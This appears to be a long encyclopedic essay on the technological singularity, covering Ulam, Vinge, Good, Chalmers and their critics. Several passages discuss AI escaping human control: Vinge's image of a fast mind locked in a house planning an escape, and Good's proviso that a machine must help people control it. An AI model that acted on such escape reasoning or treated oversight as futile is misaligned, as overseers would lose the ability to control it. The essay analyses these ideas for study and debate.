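# The technological singularity as a hypothesised event: why futurists propose it, what is said of its consequences, and how it can be forecast

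## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised event in which greater-than-human intelligence changes human affairs so much that earlier models of them stop working. Most writers who expect it have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, though some have allowed for networks of people and machines that become intelligent as a whole, or for people with minds improved by biology or a computer link. Futurists disagree about whether the change would take days or decades, and whether anyone now alive can say what would follow it. Many doubt that it will happen at all. Some of this disagreement is about the world, but a fair amount comes from the word "singularity", which has gained new meanings since the 1950s while keeping the old ones.

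### Where the word comes from

The first person on record as using the word this way is the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, and the record is second-hand. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. The two trends seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam gives the conversation a single sentence, and thinking machines do not come into it. (In complex analysis an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Two mathematicians may have enjoyed the pun, but Ulam does not explain it.)

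The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. Adams later applied the law to thought and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, later applied the word "singularity" to the creation of such machines. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge dated the first use to a panel discussion in 1982. In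 *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impossible to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers already faced this difficulty, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

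Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *Technological Singularity*. He distinguished it from the idea of von Neumann, who seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's best-seller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) broadened the term's meaning again. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as "a future period" of change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He places it in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge, and treats it as the latest stage of an acceleration that began long before computers.

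### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value. For example, 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t rises from 0 towards 10, and has no value at t = 10. If t is time and the formula describes a growing quantity, the model has a singularity at the date when that quantity goes to infinity. This mathematical singularity is different from the hypothesised event of the same name.

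Exponential growth does not lead to a singular point, though people often suppose it does. Its doubling time is constant, so the quantity is finite on every date, however large it gets. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

All three quantities in the table below start at 100 and initially grow at a rate of 10 per step. The exponential quantity grows in proportion to its size, and the hyperbolic one in proportion to the square of its size. The logistic quantity grows in proportion to its size multiplied by the difference between its ceiling of 300 and its size.

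| Step | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 3 | 135 | 143 | 132 |
| 5 | 165 | 200 | 154 |
| 8 | 223 | 500 | 187 |
| 9 | 246 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 10 | 272 | infinite | 207 |
| 30 | 2,009 | no meaning | 293 |

After two steps the three quantities differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the expected error in most long-run economic statistics. Somebody with only those figures could not tell which curve they were on. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 5 steps, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, and these intervals add up to 10 steps. The logistic quantity reaches its inflexion point, where growth starts to slow, at 150, a little before step 5, when the exponential quantity has reached only 159.

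*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives the general rule for a stock of knowledge X that grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Any exponent above 1 produces a singular point, and any exponent below 1 makes growth slower than exponential. The rule determines whether the model has a singular point, but not when it occurs. The hyperbolic column above has an exponent of 2 and reaches its singular point at step 10. With an exponent of 1.01 and the same initial growth, it would do so at step 1,000.

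A doubly exponential curve, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, grows faster than any exponential but has no singular point, because the quantity is finite at every date. Kurzweil, who thought infinite information too unlikely, tentatively settled on this kind of growth.

Sandberg reads a singular point, where a modelled quantity becomes infinite, as a sign that the model is leaving the range where it applies, much as the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories. Hardly anyone thinks a real quantity would reach infinity, so on this view critics who dismiss the whole idea as unphysical for that reason have been misled by the name. Several researchers fitted world population to a hyperbola, for example, and the fit was good until about 1970, when the observed numbers began to fall away from the curve as families became smaller. Enthusiasts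 should be cautious too, because the date on which a formula fails shows only that something the model leaves out has to take over around then, not what it will be.

### The black-hole sense

The other picture, which Brand (1999) explains for lay readers in *The Singularity*, comes from astrophysics. When a giant star above a certain mass dies, it can collapse so far that not even light can escape its gravity. The boundary past which light cannot return is the event horizon, and at the centre is the singularity. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down there.

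The black hole comparison concerns what an observer can see, and involves no growth curve or date. An outsider gets no signal from inside a black hole, however good the telescope. If the comparison with history holds, people who live before the event could not find out what comes after it by studying harder. Vinge's 1983 column compared the coming transition to the centre of the black hole, but the comparison depends mainly on the horizon, which hides the centre.

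Brand adds that the horizon may not lie in the same place for everyone. People close to the leading edge of technology might cross it and still understand their world, while others were affected by changes they could not understand. Brand also worried that people who regard the future past some date as unknowable start to value haste, and to see behaviour they would once have thought reckless as decisive.

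Answering a group of commentators in 1998, Vinge traced the singularity metaphor to general relativity and, through it, to mathematical modelling, where a smooth, simple model fails at some point and a more complicated description must replace it. Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite, and agreed that this implication was probably the name's greatest weakness. One commentator proposed "the transcendence" instead, which Vinge liked apart from its religious overtones.

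### Three claims in one word

People who say that the singularity is coming usually claim that it will be a distinct event, a break that historians could later roughly date, that greater-than-human intelligence will cause it, and that nobody can foresee its consequences. A person can hold any one of these three claims without the others.

Judging by Ulam's sentence, von Neumann expected a break but did not tie it to superior minds. The nanotechnology enthusiasts Brand describes did not either, and expected the turning point to come from tiny machines that could copy themselves. Vinge disagreed with them, arguing that without superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best humans in practically every field, the design problems would become too complex and progress as a whole would level off.

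Superhuman intelligence might also arrive without any abrupt change. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, machine ability rises at a constant rate while human ability stays the same, so machines eventually overtake humans and stay ahead without any acceleration. Sandberg also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people are much better at noticing differences in intelligence near their own level than differences far below it. Observers might therefore report a sudden leap even if progress had been steady, and their sense of having lived through an event would partly reflect their own level of intelligence.

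In the 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that a wider variety of minds would probably emerge but denied that they would be beyond understanding. He argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted to having no "killer argument" against this and defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past. Events can be unpredictable even without superior minds. Sandberg describes Hamacher's market model, in which ordinary supply and demand set prices step by step. For some shapes of the supply and demand curves, small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the market grow exponentially, making forecasts worthless beyond a certain point in the future.

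The same evidence can support these claims to different degrees. Fast progress in AI is a reason to think that greater-than-human intelligence may arrive, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a sharp break, and a still weaker one to think that nobody can know anything about life afterwards. Similarly, showing that technological growth must level off would not show that it will do so before machines outthink people. Vinge's 1998 summary included only the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the soft version of unpredictability. Vinge called sheer speed "just a plausible side effect".

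### Sorting the meanings

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He found it annoying to see the three mixed together.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that minds smarter than any human will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is, just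 as predicting a chess program's moves requires playing at its level. The Intelligence Explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, has as its core claim that smarter minds can create still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that this process becomes a runaway feedback loop that produces superintelligence before reaching physical limits.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the Intelligence Explosion, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than the trend. The Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion also conflict with each other, because saying that the explosion ends in superintelligence near the limits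 of physics is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Three match Yudkowsky's schools, though Sandberg calls Vinge's the "prediction horizon". The others are technology that speeds up its own improvement, simply the arrival of superintelligence, a phase transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point of a logistic curve, and progress that literally becomes infinite, which few if any people find plausible. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) kept the same nine and again noted that the change might be local or global, fast or slow.

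Unlike the other meanings, the inflexion point simply labels the moment of fastest change as the singularity. Yudkowsky dismissed it because it defines a term without making an argument. It does, however, lend itself to scepticism, because if technology as a whole follows an S-curve, the period of rapid change is temporary. Sandberg lists the forecaster Theodore Modis, a sharp critic of Kurzweil, under this meaning.

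Proponents describe the singularity in three main ways: as an event beyond which prediction fails, as a runaway process of machines improving themselves, or as a stage on a long curve of accelerating change. Sceptics hold that no such event is coming. People who hold these four views disagree about whether growth that feeds on itself leads to an event at a definite point in time, how much anyone can know about the consequences for humanity, and how to date something without precedent. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had already begun, which also raises the question of how anyone would check.

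## Vinge's view: an event beyond which prediction fails

Vinge thought that forecasting would stop working soon after the first greater-than-human mind appeared, because minds more intelligent than the forecasters' would then be shaping events. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the conference version of the essay, begins with four routes to such a mind. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman intelligences, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

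Vinge was more confident because there were several routes to the singularity, any one of which would be enough. In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) again called the breadth of the work one of the strongest arguments for the singularity, and added a route through tiny networked sensors and processors in everyday objects. But three of the original four routes rely on better computer hardware, and Vinge's 2003 notes to the essay pointed out that the biological one does too, indirectly. All four could therefore stall if computing did. Vinge also relied on the hardware trend when he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

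### From faster thinking to a break

In Vinge's argument, natural selection tests a new kind of animal by letting it live or die, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can imagine the results of an action and drop bad ideas without acting on them. Vinge reckoned that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than brains would open a similar gap over people, and one of the problems they could work on is how to build still more intelligent minds.

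Hanson tested this reasoning in a September 1998 message to the mailing list where critics were discussing Vinge's idea. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and found two facts that did not fit. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became far faster, but the rate of progress did not change much.

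The second fact is less damaging than it looks, because people were still doing the slow part of the work. If computers did nine-tenths of a research project infinitely fast while people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the project would go only ten times faster. A machine that could also do the last tenth would remove that limit, and this is the case that interested Vinge. The first fact is harder to answer. It implies that progress can be driven by something other than thinking speed, such as larger populations or better ways of sharing knowledge, which faster machines would not automatically supply. A simulation also cannot replace every experiment, since its results are only as good as its makers' knowledge.

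At the singularity, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected this break because the most capable actors would no longer be human, which was not true of the changes that agriculture and the Industrial Revolution brought. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of an intelligence explosion, which was that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Speed alone would not make prediction fail, because a forecaster who knew that everything would happen ten times faster could keep the old models and move the dates forward.

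His fiction had already stated the idea more precisely. Brand describes three stories from the mid-1980s whose characters, after a period cut off from time, find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They work out that inventions that once took years had come to take months and then days, until the record stopped. They name the event the Singularity and explain that "extrapolation breaks down" there, so people would need new models, which are beyond human intelligence. Only this last claim makes the future unknowable, because science often needs new models that people can understand. Physicists, for example, had to replace Newton's theory of gravity for extreme cases, and they understand the replacement.

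### Why Vinge treats it as one event

Vinge's singularity begins when the first mind greater than a human one appears. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, he called his claim "very narrow". He said that once people could make a machine as smart as themselves, it would be "only a small leap" to a smarter one, and that would end the human era.

The size of the leap from human-level machines to superintelligence is open to dispute. For the 1998 debate *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. One of them, the philosopher Max More, found human-level machines fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he talked to had more trouble believing in the human-level machine. Their intuitions do not show that going from there to superintelligence is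 easy.

Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined one of them protesting that the earlier models had all been "catatonic" and the team was only adjusting some parameters. Everything might then change within a month or two, or even a day or two. In a 2008 article that Gizmodo quotes, he gave two reasons for thinking the change could take only hours. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and the other was the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

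The worm shows how quickly a program can spread, not how quickly it can become more intelligent. The rise of humans does suggest that a new kind of mind can bring a large speed-up. If the next speed-up were a thousandfold, a century of progress would take about five weeks. But the comparison gives no reason to choose a factor of a thousand, and the rise of humans was very slow by human standards.

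Vinge knew the timing was uncertain. His 2003 notes distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) allowed that people might argue about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. The singularity would then be a single event only in the sense that the Industrial Revolution was one. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, but when he ranked the possibilities in another 1998 message, he put a very hard one first. His second was that there would be no singularity because people would never learn to manage complex software.

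Vinge still thought the rise of humans was the most recent comparable event, but by 2010 the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, seemed to him perhaps closer to what was happening. That explosion took millions of years, and he suggested that the coming era could see as much change in decades. This comparison fits a single threshold less well, because it suggests many kinds of mind appearing over a period, with no obvious first one to date the event by.

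### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished minds that surpass human minds by being faster from minds that surpass them by being different. He called the first kind, a human-like mind running at high speed, weak superhumanity. He introduced the term while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the readers do. At that ratio, a prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week that passes for the masters.

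Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is harder to describe. To illustrate it, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight if a dog's mind ran at very high speed. Copying a human brain into software and speeding it up would produce only weak superhumanity. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

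This distinction reveals a gap in the argument. The comparison between natural selection, human thought and machine simulation is about speed, so it supports only weak superhumanity. A society of very fast people would soon advance far beyond everyone else, but its aims would be recognisable, and its members could explain their discoveries to anyone patient enough. The claim that nobody could understand the aftermath requires strong superhumanity. Vinge hinted at a connection in the conference version of the essay, where he remarked in brackets that a dog's mind might be a different matter if it were "cleverly rewired" before being speeded up. Fast minds might use their extra time to redesign themselves into different ones. Vinge's view depends on whether they could do so quickly, which is also the main question for the runaway view.

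A chimpanzee cannot foresee or understand a parliament, so such gaps between minds are possible, but this does not show that there is another gap above the human level. People may already have crossed the important threshold when they acquired language and abstract thought, which is roughly what Hanson replied. The new minds would also arise differently, since no ape designed the first humans, whereas people would build the machines and choose at least some of their features. Vinge himself used this difference when he wrote that "we are the initiators" and still have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

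### The opaque wall

In the 1993 essay, Vinge returned to the science-fiction writers he had discussed in his *Omni* column, who were perhaps the first to feel the effects of this limit on prediction. Authors who try to keep their stories technically plausible could once place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" close to the present. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond it. In his 2003 notes, Vinge mentions a "bag of tricks" that writers had developed for ruling out superhuman machines or keeping them away from the plot.

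The writers' trouble is weak evidence that such a wall exists. It arose because they assumed that superhuman minds were coming, so it illustrates a consequence of that assumption but does not support it. Novelists also need characters and scenes, while a few general statements may be enough for a forecaster. The SF Encyclopedia notes a suggestion that past versions of our culture could not have predicted today's networked life. If so, people have passed through at least one such wall and can still understand the world around them.

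Vinge stated the strong version of his claim in 1995, when he said that things after the event would be "completely unknowable". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said they would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. Yet he said a good deal about them. In the 1993 essay he discusses the social life of superhuman minds, the problems of immortality and the possible fates of humanity, and suggests that good and evil, as people now understand them, may not apply. In *Singular Visionary*, the 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that the singularity might explain why nobody has found other intelligent life, since advanced civilisations could be too weird to interact with. By 1998 he thought self-destruction explained it better. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he answered "About four hours" when someone at a 2007 talk asked how long AIs would be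 smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around.

In 1998 Vinge wrote that he liked to speculate about the aftermath of the singularity, usually after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". He also gave a practical reason: if the takeoff were soft, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. He described one kind of superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human mind, but an enormous unconscious part would give it extraordinarily good intuitions.

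All of this is inconsistent with the analogy of the flatworm, which can say nothing about opera, but it is consistent with Vinge's milder claim of 1998 that progress would become less knowable. Someone who holds that claim can describe general features, such as fast communication between minds, and still have no idea what those minds would want or do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argued that some knowledge of the aftermath is possible. Under the milder claim, however, the limit on prediction is a matter of degree. Some forecasts would fail at the event and others would still hold, and a forecaster would have to work out which.

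### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He thought it would happen even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without such rules.

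This argument from incentives seems to conflict with Vinge's claim that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. A government that accepted that claim would have less reason to race to build one. Vinge would presumably answer that nobody can tell which advance is the last safe one. Every step before the threshold brings an advantage, and the event may surprise the people who cause it. This addition strengthens the argument but makes it less general, since a reliable warning that the threshold was near would change the incentives. The argument also assumes that rivals could not agree on a ban and verify compliance.

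Vinge was wary of his own attraction to the idea. Responding to Yudkowsky in 1998, he observed that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true. He did not treat inevitability as a reason to do nothing, and in 2005 he recommended public research on "intelligence amplification", his term for using computers to make people smarter, partly because it might let researchers keep up with events. He was most frightened by the possibility of an arms race between two states, in which decades' worth of spying and counter-spying would take place in the last few hours.

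### Signs that it is coming, and signs that it is not

In his 1993 essay, Vinge tried to describe what people should see before the singularity. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work, fulfilling old predictions of technological unemployment. He also expected new ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

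Over the next fourteen years Vinge added other signs. Unlike most believers, he gave as much attention to evidence that would count against his view.

| What to watch | If the singularity is coming | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Exponential improvement continues | Improvement levels off, because nobody can automate the design work |
| Software | Large systems come from unpredictable, biology-like methods | Programmers still engineer it by hand, and big projects fail spectacularly |
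| Research | The best groups do not run short of skilled people | Basic research stagnates for lack of better computers |

In 1993, experts disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. At a workshop the year before, some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could have put the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

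Ten years later Vinge decided that he had left out the best argument against the singularity, which was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain but lack the software to organise it into a mind. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware went from a thousand times its starting power to a million times, software would only become twice as effective. Exponential growth in hardware would then give only linear gains. He did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

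Some of these signs are more informative than others. Automation and the faster spread of ideas have accompanied industrial growth for two centuries, and someone who expects only continued acceleration would predict them too. Lasting unemployment would be stronger evidence, provided, as Vinge himself specified, that people were not just moving between kinds of work. The most specific sign concerns software. In 1998 Vinge wrote that if biology-like methods took over, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Modern neural networks, which developers train instead of programming rule by rule, fit the methods he described, though not quite his schedule. They are evidence against the future in which software is still engineered by hand, but much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to understand what comes afterwards.

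### A future without a singularity

In the 2007 talk Vinge considered the possibility that he was wrong. He imagined ageing nerds in retirement homes in 2040, asking why the singularity hadn't happened. In this scenario, some software projects had failed so badly that their owners abandoned them. Customers then saw little point in buying more powerful hardware, so manufacturers slowed down, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, ended without reaching any physical limit. Research that needed better computers slowed too. People came to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

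Long-term planning would then become useful again, because humans would still be in charge. Vinge sketched three courses history might take over thousands of years: a return to the threat of all-out nuclear war, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, or a cycle in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and survivors rebuild it. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

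Vinge did not think any of this was the most likely future. In both 2007 and 2010, he called the singularity the most likely outcome that did not involve a catastrophe, and in 2010 he kept to his original dates. Asked whether people had learned more about what the world would be like after the singularity, he answered "no", but he thought they might have learned something about the run-up to it.

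## The runaway view: self-improving machines bring the change about

People who hold the runaway view think they know more about the singularity than Vinge did. They say that machines that design better machines will cause it, and they expect to foresee part of its course, such as which kinds of research the machines will take over first and what will slow them down. They also have more to prove, because a runaway requires a long, sustained series of improvements, whereas Vinge's event required only one mind greater than a human one.

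### Good's argument

The computing pioneer Alan Turing expected something similar in 1951, when he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton would add only a little to that cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before, and guessed that the date would be 1978.

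The famous version of this view is a five-sentence paragraph in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The blog post *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces the paragraph in full.

The opening sentence defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that was better than everyone at mathematics but worse at planning experiments would not meet this definition.

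Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a machine better than itself. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind, but "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large team drawing on decades of other people's work would probably have built it. The machine could therefore outdo every member of that team without outdoing the team as a whole. Even if it did design a better machine, the one after that might improve on it only slightly.

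Good then concludes that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, which makes the conclusion seem unconditional. The condition is also hard to meet. People would be relying on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before they knew how to keep it cooperative. Good adds that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

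Despite the danger, Good's paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he had noticed in 1962 that the explosion might depend on the machine's motives, since a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In the 1965 paper, as quoted by organism.earth, he called it "more probable than not" that all this would happen in the twentieth century. He declined to guess how the later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

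### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers quoted Good's paragraph, without the proviso, at the start of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He then restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
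3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

It follows that there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. These long periods make the premises easier to defend, but the argument could be sound even if the change took most of a lifetime, so anyone who expects a short transition needs further reasons.

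For premise 1, Chalmers relies mainly on the possibility of copying a brain. If the brain is a machine and people can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, there will be human-level AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this second argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who considers the question will live on a planet where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

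Premise 2 holds only if people build the first human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent than the brain it copies, although simulated researchers might help to find a method that is extendible. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

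Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, machines become a hundred times as intelligent in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the machines never get more than about 21 percent above where they started. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence.

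### Ceilings, disasters and refusals

The series could stop if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. Good suggested in 1962 that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. He thought other explanations for the limits of human intelligence were more likely, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, which would not be an obstacle for a machine. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the maximum. This is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is just above us, but we cannot infer from it how much higher the ceiling is.

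A war, a technological accident or a shortage of resources could also stop progress. Chalmers points out that most feedback loops in nature run out of a resource such as energy, but he expects there to be enough resources for many generations of machines.

Chalmers considers a decision not to build the machines the most likely obstacle. People might lose interest or impose a ban, and advanced machines might conclude that creating successors was not in their interests. A believer could answer that a single machine with a strong desire to build greater ones would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first of its kind, but otherwise its rivals might be able to stop it. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try one, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.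 Vinge makes the same argument from competition. Chalmers's conclusion is about what people and machines will be able to do, so someone who expects an effective worldwide ban can still accept it.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good and Chalmers both write as if intelligence were a single quantity that could keep increasing. Many researchers doubt this even for humans, and it is less clear still that one scale could cover both people and machines. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's ordinary judgements.

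His main reply is that the argument does not depend on intelligence. It requires only some self-improving ability, meaning that a system with more of the ability can build systems with more still. Programming might be one such ability. If other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, tend to rise with programming ability, they will rise too.

This reply works, but it narrows the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability might barely improve the ability to make peace. Chalmers answers that the link can be indirect. For example, better designers may be better at creating happy systems even if they are no happier themselves. He leaves open how closely any of these abilities are connected, which is an empirical question.

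### Whether each step is harder than the last

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, that teacher could train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the human brain would eventually limit further improvement. Machine designers can change the machine itself as well as what they teach it, so the two cases may differ, but Good's paragraph does not show that they do.

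Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

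Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers.

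That is true, but machines could still make up for harder problems by working faster or in greater numbers. As a fallback, Chalmers writes that even if machines were close to the limit of intelligence, one that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us. Thorstad is also objecting to a very large explosion, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to getting a little beyond current knowledge, and Vinge's event might not require much more than that.

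### Why the change might be short

As long as people do an essential part of AI research, their speed limits the whole process. Once machines can do all of it, each improvement in the machines speeds up the search for the next. Believers expect a distinct transition mainly because they think machines will at some point be able to do all of the research.

In an early version of the argument, which Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If machines as fast as people take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines are then twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The example also ignores the time needed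 to manufacture each new chip, which does not shrink just because the designers think faster.

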